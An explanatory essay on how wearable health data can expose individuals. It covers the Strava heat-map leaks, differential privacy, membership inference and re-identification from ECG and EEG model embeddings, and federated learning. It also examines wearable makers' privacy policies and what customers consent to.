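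Hiding small counts eventually stopped the attack. When Guan and colleagues replaced every count of five or fewer with zero, the attack's AUROC fell below 0.55, close to random guessing. But this also removed 99% of the nonzero counts, leaving very little data for studying how people move.

In these tests, half of the groups included the target. An attacker who checked millions of people against a small study would get mostly false matches, as happens when searching for a heartbeat among many people. The attack is therefore more dangerous when someone already has reason to suspect a particular person took part.

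None of these experiments used averages of sleep, heart rate or disease risk, so they don't show how well the attack would work on wearable data. An average heart rate doesn't rule anyone out the way a zero count does, and a monthly figure for a whole city contains far less detail than 360,000 counts. Hourly averages for a small team over a year would be closer to what Guan and colleagues tested.

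### The Strava heat map

In November 2017, Strava, whose app records runs and bike rides, published a global "heat map" of where its users exercised, with busier routes appearing brighter. It is the best-known privacy failure involving combined data from fitness trackers. The map included about one billion activities by 27 million users between 2015 and 2017, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Fitness Tracking & Privacy*.

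In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, pointed out that US military bases were clearly recognisable on Strava's activity map, which was built from 27 million people's data. In a city, thousands of people's routes overlap, but in a war zone, soldiers may be almost the only people wearing fitness trackers. Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018) explains that even one soldier's patrol route could be visible. Parts of the map therefore showed the movements of only one or a few people.

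The map revealed places and routines. DFRLab's *Data and Defense* describes the busiest jogging routes at Russian bases in Syria. It also describes a building complex in southern Russia that ordinary maps didn't mark as military, although running patterns there suggested a base. *US bases, troops are once again being exposed by Strava* (Slayton, 2026) reports that the map exposed a previously unknown US base in Niger. Bellingcat notes that most of the sites were already visible in satellite images. The map added information about where people moved inside them.

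The heat map contained no names, but DFRLab's researchers found some through "segments", stretches of route on which Strava users publicly compare their times. They looked for segments inside military sites, and from a segment they could open users' profiles. Many profiles contained photographs of the users and their friends, and some gave real names. Silicon Republic's *Strava global heatmap might be too hot to handle for the military* reports that Strava had excluded activities marked as private, but this didn't protect soldiers who had left their activities public.

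Childs, Nolting and Das (2023), in *Heat Marks the Spot*, tested whether a later version of Strava's heatmap, which could include data from private accounts unless the user opted out, could reveal where ordinary users live. They used software to look for bright lines that left the road and ended at a house, and found 143,799 such points in Arkansas, Ohio and North Carolina. To check the results, they searched Strava for users by town and found the home addresses of 11,165 of them in voter records.

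A user with the average number of activities had a 37.5% chance of living within 100 metres of one of these points. This doesn't mean an attacker could identify 37.5% of homes, because some homes would be near a point by chance, and an attacker who knew the user's town would still have to check every point in it. Of 20 matches the researchers examined by hand, 17 showed a clear trace at the user's home, and one of the others came from a neighbour's activity. In 262 of 638 towns, an attacker could check all the points by visiting at most 20 places.

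Childs said in an NC State news release that Strava had told the researchers it shares heat map data only where several users are active. The researchers still found some homes, possibly because a minimum number of users offers little protection if one person makes nearly all the trips and a few neighbours or visitors make the rest. Childs and colleagues suggest also deleting the part of each route between the house and the road, which would hide the home while leaving the popular routes on the map.

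Later Strava cases mostly involved posts by individual users. In the StravaLeaks investigation, reporters from the French newspaper *Le Monde* looked for people who ran near President Macron's weekend house and compared their later runs with the president's trips abroad. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the reporters used photographs to confirm that these people were bodyguards, some of whom had used their real names on Strava. Slayton reports that in March 2026 a sailor's runs revealed the exact position of the French aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle.

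The following month, the i Paper found 519 people who had publicly recorded exercise at British military sites, according to the5krunner's *Strava Exposes 519 UK Military Personnel at Nuclear Bases* (2026). The newspaper's reporters learned their names and, through linked profiles, where they lived. In August, Sky News found more than 1,300 Strava users who had logged workouts at military sites in the Middle East, as Slayton reports. At one base in Jordan, the runs clustered around the barracks. An attack on the base's housing in July killed three soldiers, but Slayton cites no evidence that Iran used Strava to choose the target.

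A better heat map would not have protected any of these people, because the information came from their own public posts.

### Differential privacy

Hiding small groups or deleting the ends of routes makes particular attacks harder. Differential privacy is a more general defense that adds random noise to a published result to limit how much the result can depend on any one person, whatever else an attacker knows.

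Suppose two datasets are identical except for one person's record. Let *P*₁(*R*) be the probability that the published result falls within some range *R* when the data holder uses the first dataset, and *P*₂(*R*) the same probability for the second. The publishing method satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair in either order and every choice of *R*:

$$P_1(R) \le e^{\varepsilon} \times P_2(R)$$

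Under ε-differential privacy, changing one person's data can make any result at most *e*^ε times as likely. This factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1, and 22,000 for ε = 10. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Palmer is in a dataset, a result published with ε = 1 can raise this to at most 73%. The limit is about 52% for ε = 0.1 but above 99.99% for ε = 10, so an ε that large gives very little protection.

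The Laplace mechanism is a standard way to meet this definition. The data holder first works out the sensitivity, Δ, which is the most that one person's data can change the result. It then adds noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero, with scale Δ/ε. The scale is also the average size of the error. For an average of *n* risk scores between 0 and 100%, replacing one person's score can change the result by at most 100/*n* points, so:

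$$\text{published average} = \text{true average} + \mathrm{Lap}\!\left(\frac{100}{n\varepsilon}\right)$$

The table shows the average error, in percentage points, for a small team and a large group:

| ε | 12 people | 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 8.3 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.001 |

With ε = 1, the average for 10,000 people remains accurate enough for almost any purpose. But the true average for Palmer's team is 20%, and the published figure could easily be 10% or 30%. About one time in 20, it would be wrong by more than 25 percentage points.

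The noise also defeats the subtraction attack. When the manager multiplies the team's average by 12, the noise grows to 100 points on average, and the same happens with the average for the other 11. After subtraction, the estimate of Palmer's score would be wrong by 150 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. Palmer would have the same protection in a group of 10,000, because the noise in the total would still average 100 points. The larger group's average would be accurate because that noise is divided by 10,000 instead of 12.

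Repeated publication weakens the guarantee, because anyone can average many noisy figures to cancel out much of the noise. In the simplest accounting, the ε values add up. A company that wanted to publish a daily average for a year with a total ε of 1 would have to use an ε of 1/365 each day. The average error would then be 3.65 points for 10,000 people and about 3,000 points for the team of 12. More refined accounting allows somewhat less noise, but an accurate daily dashboard for a small team can't also offer strong differential privacy.

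The guarantee also depends on whether it covers a person's whole record or only part of it. When Guan and colleagues added enough noise to protect a single visit to one place with ε = 1, their attack still had an AUROC above 0.9 because each person made many visits. On the phone data, the AUROC was 0.84 even when the attacker knew only a tenth of the target's movements and the data holder also hid counts of one. When the noise protected a person's whole day with ε = 1 or less, the AUROC fell below 0.55. If a ring company added only enough noise to protect one night, it would do much less to hide someone who contributes 300 nights.

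Real deployments of differential privacy vary widely in both ε and what it covers. Guan and colleagues report that Facebook used ε = 0.45 per event for data on shared links, while Apple has used values from 2 to 16 for each user's daily data. Neither example concerns sleep averages or disease risk. To judge a ring company's promise of differential privacy, a customer would need to know both the ε and what it covers.

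Adding random noise to group counts can fail to stop an attacker who plans for it. Pyrgelis and colleagues found that differential privacy, which adds such noise, generally worked against their attacks but made the counts noticeably less useful. When they trained the attacking program on counts with similar noise, the protection fell by up to 83%.

### Noise in a small medical dataset

In *Differentially Private EEG Feature Anonymization*, Sadiq and Toorani (2026) tested the method on clinical brain recordings from 17 patients, five of whom had epilepsy according to their records. They condensed each patient's recordings into 363 numbers, such as the strength of slow and fast brain waves at each electrode. They wanted to release a protected record for each patient, so they added noise to every patient's numbers instead of to a group average.

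The researchers then trained a program to recognise epilepsy and measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on patients with and without the disease. Guessing gives 0.5. The program reached 0.675 on the original data, but exactly 0.5 after the researchers added Gaussian noise with ε = 10, because it classified all 17 patients as having epilepsy. The amount of noise explains the loss. The researchers had first limited the overall size of each patient's record to 2 units, while the noise across all 363 numbers had a typical overall size of about 38, or 19 times as much. Even with this much noise, ε = 10 is a weak privacy guarantee.

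In another test, the researchers added Laplace noise, and balanced accuracy fell to 0.342, which is worse than guessing. Yet the noise was only about a nineteenth of what a formal guarantee at ε = 10 would have required. With so few patients, the exact scores mean little. Even without noise, the program had correctly classified only three of the five epilepsy patients, and the researchers tried each noise setting only once. They also didn't test whether anyone could identify the patients before or after the noise was added.

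A larger dataset would probably lose less of its usefulness, since a program that learns from thousands of noisy records can average out some of the noise. A hospital with 17 patients can't do this, and studies of rare diseases often have the same problem.

Even perfect differential privacy would not prevent people from using group statistics to draw conclusions about individuals, because it hides each person's contribution while preserving what is true of the group. If a company accurately reports that night-shift workers have an average predicted disease risk of 40%, a manager may assume that an employee has a high risk because she works nights, even if she never wore a smart ring.

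## What a trained model reveals about the people in its data

Like an average, a trained model is calculated from many people's data, but it can contain millions of numbers, and some of them may depend noticeably on one person's recordings. A company that doesn't want to hand over recordings can share a model or its outputs in three main ways.

The company can publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run any recording through the model as often as they like and inspect every step of the calculation. The company can't take the weights back once they are published, and deleting Ruth Palmer's recordings doesn't change a model already trained on them.

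A model's developer can also keep the weights private and offer a scoring service, which takes a recording and returns a number, such as a disease risk or a signal-quality rating. A single score reveals little, but a user can send thousands of recordings and compare the scores.

Or it can share embeddings. A research partner might receive a list of 256 numbers for each of Palmer's nights instead of her pulse recording. There is still one record per person per night, although this looks safer than sharing the recording.

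All three may allow membership inference about the training data. Embeddings can also reveal who a person is or what that person is like, even if the model never trained on their data.

### How training can group recordings by person

In contrastive training, developers decide which recordings count as a match. SleepFM's developers matched different signals from the same five minutes. *Large-Scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals* (Abbaspourazad, Elachqar and colleagues, 2023), a study by Apple researchers, instead matched two recordings from the same participant. It used 20 million one-minute pulse recordings from about 141,000 Apple Watch wearers and 3.7 million ECGs from about 107,000. All had consented to take part in a research study.

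For a batch of *N* pairs, the main part of the loss resembles SleepFM's:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(h_1^i,\,h_2^i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(h_1^i,\,h_2^j)/\tau)}$$

Here *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the embeddings of the two recordings in a pair. Reducing the loss moves the embeddings of each person's recordings closer together and farther from those of other people's recordings.

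The constant *τ* was 0.04, which makes the push strong. If Palmer's two recordings have a similarity of 0.9, and one of them has a similarity of 0.5 with a stranger's, the term for her own pair is *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the term for the pair with the stranger. Abbaspourazad and colleagues also added a smaller term that penalises an embedding for lying close to its nearest neighbour in the batch, which spreads people's embeddings further apart.

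The researchers took 20 recordings from each of ten participants and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions. Each participant's recordings formed a cluster, and the clusters were tighter for ECG than for the pulse. Ten people are too few to show how well an embedding would identify someone among thousands, and the researchers did not measure that. The average participant had pulse recordings from 93 different days, so most matching pairs probably came from different days. This training rewards the network for finding whatever stays the same in a person's pulse, so it may recover some of the identifying information that simpler comparisons lost within a day.

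Training a model to match two recordings from the same person gives developers better health models, but it also does the most to group the data by person. When Abbaspourazad and colleagues instead matched two distorted copies of one recording, the average error in estimating age from the pulse embeddings rose from 3.2 to 6.6 years, and the AUROC for telling men from women fell from 0.99 to 0.87.

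### Detecting who was in the training data

A model often fits its training data slightly better than new data, and an attacker can look for that difference. Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), from the same group that matched heartbeats across public ECG datasets, tested this in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*. They trained two contrastive models and two masked-reconstruction models, which learn by filling in hidden parts of a recording. Each model trained on one of five public ECG datasets at a time.

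The researchers cut the recordings into 10-second windows, with a new window starting every five seconds. One window is weak evidence, so they pooled up to 2,000 windows per person and tried three kinds of access:

- With scores only, the attacker averages the person's 50 highest scores. For a masked model, the score measures how accurately the model fills in the hidden parts. For a contrastive model, it measures how similar the embeddings of two distorted copies of a window are.
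- With scores and some known members, the attacker trains a small network on four summaries of each person's scores, such as their average and their maximum.
- With embeddings, the attacker averages the person's embeddings and measures the distance to the five closest known members.

The table gives the AUROC for one model of each type, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Training dataset | Contrastive, scores only | Contrastive, embeddings | Masked, scores only | Masked, embeddings |
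|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG quality study | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Heart failure | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Long-term monitoring | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Abnormal heart rhythms | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| High blood pressure | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

On the first two datasets, the embeddings of both contrastive models separated members from non-members perfectly, while those of the masked model in the table were close to useless for this attack. But masked training is not safe in general, since an attack on the second masked model reached an AUROC of 0.94 on the ECG quality study using scores alone. A company that withholds embeddings and returns only a number may therefore still reveal who took part. Giving the attacker a trained network didn't always help, and on the second masked model it lowered the AUROC to 0.72.

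Leakage was much weaker on the high blood pressure dataset, which was the largest. With a threshold meant to flag only 1% of non-members, the attack on the contrastive model's embeddings found 26% of members, and the attack on the masked model's found 6%. If an insurer used the better attack to check 1,000 people, ten of whom had been in the study, the attack would flag two or three of the ten and about ten of the others, so roughly four in five flags would be wrong.

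### Recognising the dataset instead of the person

The perfect scores come from very few people. The number of windows and the length of the recordings imply that the heart failure dataset contained about 15 recordings and the ECG quality study at most 20. Wang and colleagues used about as many non-members as members, then divided both into groups for building the attack, setting its threshold and testing it. A perfect score therefore means the attack made no mistakes on a handful of people, which is too few to measure a 1% false-alarm rate. Dataset size doesn't fully explain the differences in leakage, because the long-term dataset had only about seven recordings but leaked less than the two somewhat larger ones.

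A bigger problem is that all the non-members came from other datasets, recorded with different equipment on different kinds of patient. The original recordings contained between 128 and 1,000 readings a second, and converting them to a common rate can leave traces that a network detects. Everyone in the heart failure dataset had heart failure, so an attack could score perfectly on it by recognising the disease or the recording device, without detecting whether the model had trained on any particular person.

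Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. They argue that linking a recording to the hospital or study that contributed to a model is a privacy risk in itself, which is true if the attacker doesn't already know where the recording came from. But someone who has a copy of Palmer's hospital ECG will often know which hospital made it. If the attacker has an ECG from her watch instead, it won't contain traces of the hospital's equipment, and an attack that depends on them could fail to identify her as a member. The researchers also appear to have tested members with the same recordings that trained the models, and few attackers would have those.

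The same difficulty has misled researchers who study text models. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that if the members are web pages from before 2023 and the non-members are later ones, a program can separate them by date without using the model. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) controls for this by repeating the attack on a "blind" model trained on entirely different data. Any success against the blind model must come from differences between the datasets, so only the extra success against the real model counts as a leak.

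The ECG audit had no such control. Wang and colleagues could also have left some patients from each dataset out of training and used them as non-members. Until someone runs one of these checks, the audit is good evidence that embeddings can show which dataset a recording resembles, but much weaker evidence that they show whose recordings trained the model.

### Recognising a known person from brain recordings

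An embedding can identify someone if the attacker already has a named embedding of the same person. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (Tai, 2026) tested three EEG foundation models on waking recordings of 20 people. Tai averaged some of each person's embeddings, then matched other embeddings to the closest average. This picked the right person 95% of the time with BIOT, 76% with LaBraM and 47% with EEGPT, compared with 5% for guessing. In a separate run with BIOT, leaving a time gap between the known and unknown samples lowered the success rate from 92% to 82%.

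On sleep recordings, LaBraM's embeddings matched only 20% of samples to the right person out of 13, compared with 8% expected from guessing. These recordings had two EEG channels instead of 16, closer to what a sleep headband provides. The result is reassuring for headband users, but it covers one model, 13 people and short samples, while a headband company has whole nights of data.

*The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (Lin, Wu and Jung, 2026) reports stronger identification. It tested LaBraM, REVE and a third model on four datasets of 17 to 65 people each. From five seconds of waking EEG, a simple classifier identified the right person 59 to 99.5% of the time, with each person weighted equally. With REVE, the figure was at least 97% on every dataset. The dementia dataset had only one recording per person, so the classifier was trained and tested on parts of the same session and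 could have relied on electrode position as well as brain activity.

All three models learned by masked reconstruction, which doesn't require a network to group recordings by person. The models grouped them that way anyway, probably because stable differences between people account for much of the variation in EEG, and a network has to represent those differences to fill in missing signal. One such difference is the background level of slow and fast activity beneath the brain's rhythms. Removing this background from the recordings lowered identification by 9 to 19 percentage points in two of the models but made almost no difference for REVE. Masked training may therefore limit membership inference, as it did for some of the ECG models, while leaving people easy to recognise.

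The results of Lin and colleagues, who wrote more about medical accuracy than privacy, also bear on how far to trust disease predictions. An earlier study reported 90% accuracy in detecting chronic stress from one of these datasets, but the same people appeared in its training and test data. A model tested this way can seem to detect an illness when it is actually identifying the people who have it. When Lin and colleagues tested on people the model hadn't trained on, accuracy was 43 to 50%, no better than guessing.

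Adapting the models to a medical task increased the share of variation in their embeddings that came from differences between people. The share rose in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 10 to 63 percentage points. A company that fine-tunes a public model on its own customers' data could therefore increase the identifying information in its embeddings without intending to.

### Inferring traits of people the attacker has never seen

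A company with no earlier embedding of Palmer's can't find her name by matching, but it may still learn things about her. In another test, Tai trained a program to identify sleep stages from the embeddings of eight people and tested it on five others. Its balanced accuracy was 51%, compared with 20% for guessing. Knowing when a stranger was in deep sleep does little harm, but the test shows that an attacker can infer something about a person without any earlier data from them.

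Other embeddings reveal more sensitive traits, such as smoking in the case of Google's SensorFM. Embeddings of medical images can also reveal personal information. *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) inferred patients' sex from the embeddings of brain scans with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5%, and matched up to 99% of scans to another scan of the same patient. None of the five models tested had trained on these patients, so being left out of the training data did not protect them.

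An attacker who had built a detector for one company's embeddings might also be able to adapt it to a competitor's. Tai trained a program to read the strength of slow and fast brain waves from one model's embeddings, then used a linear formula to convert another model's embeddings into the first model's format. The program still worked better than chance in all six combinations, on people it had not trained on. To fit the formula, the attacker would need to run the same recordings through both models.

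Tai found little membership leakage, with AUROC values between 0.50 and 0.70. The test covered only a small classifier added on top of the EEG model, so it doesn't show whether the original training data leak. Training the classifier with differential privacy didn't stop anyone from reading sleep stages while the classifier stayed useful, which is unsurprising, since the embeddings hadn't changed. Adding random noise to the embeddings hid identity more than traits. With the strongest noise, BIOT's matching rate fell to 26%, but much of the information about brain waves remained.

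### Training a program to hide identity

In *NeuroPriv*, Gomasta, Chhaglani and Shenoy (2026) tried to remove only the private information from EEG data before the data leave the headset. They used recordings of 36 people resting or doing mental arithmetic, and condensed each stretch of EEG into 17 numbers, such as the strength of each type of brain wave. The intended task was to tell rest from arithmetic.

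NeuroPriv converts these 17 numbers into a new embedding. During training, one small network uses the embedding to do the intended task, while three opponents use it to guess the person's gender, age group and identity. The program adjusts the embedding to help the first network and hinder the other three:

$$\min_{\theta,\,h_T}\;\max_{h_G,\,h_A,\,h_I}\; L_T-\lambda_G L_G-\lambda_A L_A-\lambda_I L_I$$

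*L*<sub>T</sub> is the error on the task, the other three *L* terms are the opponents' errors on gender, age and identity, and each *λ* sets how much weight the program gives to hiding that trait. The program chooses the conversion *θ* and the task network *h*<sub>T</sub> to minimize the whole expression, while the opponents are trained to minimize their own errors. Afterwards the researchers discarded the opponents and trained new attackers from scratch. This is a fairer test because an embedding that hides a trait from one opponent may not hide it from another.

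| Balanced accuracy | Original 17 numbers | After NeuroPriv | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest or arithmetic (intended task) | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.500 |
| Gender | 0.858 | 0.563 | 0.500 |
| Age group | 0.789 | 0.467 | 0.333 |
| Identity | 0.692 | 0.206 | 0.028 |

Before the change, the 17 numbers predicted a person's gender more reliably than whether that person was doing arithmetic. NeuroPriv removed most of this information while barely affecting performance on the task. Attackers could still pick the right person about seven times as often as by guessing, and the test was small, with 36 people in one laboratory. Gomasta and colleagues also didn't check whether the embedding still revealed anything they hadn't set the program to hide, such as an illness.

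Disease prediction makes this kind of defence harder. Palmer switches between rest and arithmetic, so a program can discard what is constant about her and keep what changes. Lin and colleagues did this more directly, with a formula that removes the average differences between people from an embedding. On the same 36 people, simple classifiers could no longer identify anyone, and accuracy on the arithmetic task rose by 6 to 12 points. But dementia is a lasting difference between people, so the formula would remove signs of it too. The formula also left some identifying information in REVE's embeddings. On the sleep-deprivation dataset, a more flexible classifier still identified the right person 56% of the time.

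### Keeping the data on the device

A company could avoid collecting most of these data by running the model on the customer's own ring or phone. Model size need not prevent this, since Apple's pulse model has only 3.3 million weights. Its developers preferred a small design partly because it might one day run on a wearable.

How much this protects Palmer depends on what leaves the device. If her phone calculates her risk and shows it only to her, the company receives neither the recording nor the prediction, and it can't reanalyse her old recordings with a better model. If the phone sends the risk score to the company, the company still learns what she may most want to keep private. If it sends an embedding or a set of condensed measurements for analysis elsewhere, the problem is the one NeuroPriv addresses, in which the raw EEG never leaves the headset but the 17 numbers identify the wearer.

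Running the model on the device also puts its weights on every customer's phone, where a skilled attacker may be able to extract them. The weights could make membership inference easier against the people whose recordings trained the model. They don't expose Palmer's recordings if the company didn't train on them.

### Training without collecting the recordings

Federated learning lets a company train a model without receiving the recordings. The company sends the current model to many phones or hospitals. Each one calculates how the weights should change to fit its own data and returns only that update. The company averages the updates, uses the average to change the model and starts the next round.

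An update can still contain the data in another form. Suppose a simple model predicts sleep apnoea from Palmer's lowest heart rate, *x*₁, and her hours of sleep, *x*₂, by multiplying each by a weight and adding a constant *b*. If *ŷ* is the prediction, *y* is the truth and the loss is half the squared error, her phone calculates:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k}=(\hat{y}-y)\,x_k \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=\hat{y}-y$$

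If the phone returns 10.8 and 1.48 for the two weights and 0.2 for the constant, the company can divide the first two numbers by the third to get 54 beats a minute and 7.4 hours, exactly Palmer's figures. It also knows the model, so it can work out the prediction and subtract 0.2 to learn whether she has apnoea. If the phone combines 300 nights into one update, the same division gives only a weighted mixture of the nights' figures.

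Recovering data from a large network's updates requires a more elaborate attack. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes how an attacker starts with made-up data, calculates the update those data would produce, and adjusts the data until the calculated update matches the real one. Later versions recover data from larger batches or combine what leaks over many rounds.

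Researchers disagree about how well gradient inversion attacks work in practice. In *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) found that published attacks were impractical in a common set-up where each participant also updates running averages inside the network. They then built an attack that worked there. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) points out that many demonstrations use simplified models or idealised training conditions. The best-known attacks rebuild images or text, so they don't show how much of a night's pulse recording someone could recover.

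Most of these attacks assume that the company follows the rules and only studies what it receives. A dishonest company could alter the model it sends to Palmer's phone so that her update reveals more. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes a statistical check that her phone could run on the model before training, and reports that the check detects a wide range of such changes. To protect users, the company could also use encryption that lets it see only the sum of many people's updates, or have each phone add noise for differential privacy. The encryption hides individual updates but doesn't change the finished model, which may still reveal who helped to train it.

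Federated learning also doesn't stop the company from using the finished model on anyone. If Palmer's ring sends her nightly data to the company's servers for her sleep score, the company can run the disease model on those data, even though it collected no recordings to train the model.

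## What users are told and what they agree to

Apart from the law, what a ring company told Ruth Palmer and what she agreed to are the main limits on what it does with her nightly data. In November 2026, *Science* reported that one company had trained a model on its customers' brain recordings without explicitly telling them.

### The Muse headband

Interaxon, a Canadian company, makes Muse, an EEG headband for sleep and meditation. Bradbury (2026), in *Muse sleep band users weren't told their brain data was training AI*, summarises a year-long investigation by *Science*. Interaxon used about 50,000 hours of customers' recordings to train a "brain foundation model", after removing names and email addresses. When *Science* asked about this, chief marketing officer Nadia Kumentas agreed that the company should tell users explicitly. Interaxon then changed its privacy policy to disclose that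 it trains machine-learning models on de-identified data.

*Science* worked on the investigation with the Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network. According to Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models*, the reporters found that consumer companies hold tens of millions of hours of EEG recordings. Several companies were using them to develop similar models and had not at first stated this explicitly in their privacy policies.

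Interaxon had publicized its work on brain models. In a press release, Muse (2025) advertised a foundation model trained on "the world's largest EEG dataset". In another, Muse put its collection at more than 1 billion minutes, or about 17 million hours, so the 50,000 hours would be about 0.3% of what it held. In the abstract of a talk on Microsoft's website, its staff also described consumer use of the headbands as a source of large-scale brain data. A customer who followed the industry might have guessed where the training data came from, but any customers who checked what happened to their data would look in the privacy policy.

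The reports don't show that anyone identified a Muse user or inferred an illness from the recordings. Tech Times UK's *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To Train AI* (2026) cautions that findings from clinical EEG may not apply to Muse, which has fewer electrodes, and that the investigation did not establish whether Interaxon's model can detect seizures. Researchers have used EEG to identify people in small laboratory groups, so removing names did not necessarily make the recordings anonymous. Even if it did, customers did not get to decide whether their recordings would be used to build a commercial product.

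### What 57 companies promise

The *Science* investigation also examined 57 companies that collect brain data. Bradbury gives the main results:

- Six promised outright not to sell customers' brain recordings.
- More than two thirds let a buyer of the company take over the data.
- Eleven had a privacy policy only for visitors to their website.
- Four had no privacy policy.

Six of the 57 companies promise not to sell brain data. The other 51 might not sell it either, even though they don't promise this. It is harder to excuse that at 15 companies, about a quarter of the total, customers could not find out from a privacy policy what happens to their device's recordings.

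An earlier survey, *Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024), found similar problems. It assessed 30 consumer companies for the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of brain data. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026), 29 of the 30 appeared to have access to customers' brain data with no meaningful limits. The two surveys covered different questions, so comparing them doesn't show whether practices have improved.

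A policy can also protect less than it appears to because of how the company defines its terms. EMOTIV, a headset maker, wrote in the version of its *Privacy Policy* online in July 2025 that EEG data, on their own, are not personal information because they do "not and cannot identify you". It defined EEG data to include measures calculated from the signal, such as performance metrics. A customer who reads only the promises about "personal information" could miss that they don't cover the brain recordings.

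### Ten makers of watches, rings and bands

*Most Smart Watches, Rings, and Bands Lack Basic Transparency Reports* (Klosowski, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, compares ten wearable makers that product reviewers often recommend. The EFF read their public policies and then emailed the companies to check its findings. It looked for regular reports on how often governments ask for data, a promise to tell users about such requests, and end-to-end encryption. End-to-end encryption means that only the user's own devices can unlock the data, so the company can't read what it stores.

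| Maker | Reports on government requests | Promises to notify users | End-to-end encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the Health app |
| Google, including Fitbit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Oura | Considering it | Yes, since June 2026 | No |
| WHOOP | No | Yes | No |
| Suunto | Open to it | No promise found | No |
| Amazfit, Coros, Garmin, Hume, Polar | No | No promise found | No |

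The last column matters most for disease prediction. A company that can't read the recordings on its servers can't train a model on them or run a new one on them. To run one, it would have to put the model on the user's device, which the EFF acknowledges makes some AI features harder to build. Apple's protection ends when the user shares the data with another company's app. If Palmer wore an Apple Watch and sent its data to her ring company, the ring company could probably read it.

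Some Garmin and Polar watches work without sending data to the company's servers, although certain models then lose features or can't use the phone app. An Apple Watch owner can turn off cloud storage for health data and keep the data on the phone. The EFF did not compare how the companies use data for AI training, so readers can infer little about that from a good result in the table.

### What Oura and WHOOP allow themselves to do

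Oura and WHOOP explain how they use data in much more detail than many of the EEG companies do. The table compares Oura's June 2026 policy with WHOOP's *Full Privacy Policy* (2026).

| | Oura | WHOOP |
|---|---|---|
| Developing products | May use personal data to build AI features, with measures such as de-identification "where appropriate" | May use personal data for research and product development, and may create de-identified data for these purposes |
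| Research with others | Participants sign a separate consent form for each study in the research app | Uses de-identified wellness data for research with partners |
| Deletion | Keeps sleep and activity measurements only while the account is active | May keep de-identified or aggregated data after a customer deletes the original |
| Sale of the company | May disclose personal data in a merger, acquisition or sale | May share personal data with buyers, including during negotiations or bankruptcy |

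ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded that Oura's June policy update disclosed its use of AI and machine learning. The policy now also covers AI features that provide "new insights about your health", a phrase broad enough to include disease prediction. In its notice for US customers, Oura promises not to infer characteristics from sensitive data except for the purposes in the policy, but those purposes already include making inferences about a member's health.

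Oura says it processes health data only with consent, and that members can sometimes give consent through actions, such as adding a health-related tag in the app. Palmer might add the tag "migraine" to track her headaches without thinking of it as a legal decision. For a formal study, she would receive a form explaining the study's purpose, the data involved and how long it lasts. Oura's policy describes no such form for the company's own product development, although a model built that way could affect far more people than a study.

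WHOOP promises in its short privacy principles, "We will delete your personal data if you ask us to." But its full policy allows it to keep de-identified data derived from the deleted account. The two are consistent only if de-identified data are no longer personal. WHOOP's *Privacy Policy* (2022) made that assumption explicit by describing de-identification as "rendering the data anonymous". That claim is too strong if the remaining file contains detailed heartbeat data or months of bedtimes.

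WHOOP shares only de-identified measurements with the outside company that supplies its chatbot's language model, and that company may not keep them or train on them. But WHOOP's own terms, according to ConductAtlas, let it train AI models on users' content in aggregated and de-identified form. Customers therefore can't infer how a wearable company uses their data from the limits it places on a supplier.

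Google's rules are harder to compare because it applies one general privacy policy to many products. Google's *FAQs on privacy* explains that this policy covers Fitbit devices and Google Health services, and lists the extra health data they save. A Fitbit owner has to read the two documents together.

Few customers are likely to read any of this closely. Surfshark (2025), which sells privacy software, cites a study of wearable companies whose policies ranged from 4,408 to 12,125 words, or about 18 to 50 minutes of reading at 240 words a minute. Even someone who read the whole policy might not learn which diseases the company will try to predict, because the company may not know yet.

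### Agreeing to sleep tracking and to disease prediction

Suppose Palmer accepted her ring company's policy in 2022, agreeing to let the company record her pulse and movement to estimate her sleep. SleepFM, a model that predicts disease from sleep data, was published in 2026. If someone adapts such a model to rings, the company could run it on four years of Palmer's stored data and give her a dementia score, which nobody had mentioned when she signed up.

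Palmer's consent in 2022 covers this only if consent to an activity extends to whatever the company later learns to do with the results. That view has some merit. Sleep stages are also inferences from pulse and movement, and she bought the ring because she wanted software to tell her about her body. Many customers would see a warning about sleep apnoea as a better version of the service they paid for.

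A dementia score is further from what she bought than a better estimate of deep sleep would be. A poor sleep score matters for a day or two, while a prediction of dementia could affect her plans for decades and would interest an insurer. The less a new inference resembles the old ones in subject and consequences, the less her original consent can justify it. This principle doesn't set a sharp boundary, but it explains why a company could reasonably add a better estimate of deep sleep without asking again and should ask before adding a dementia score.

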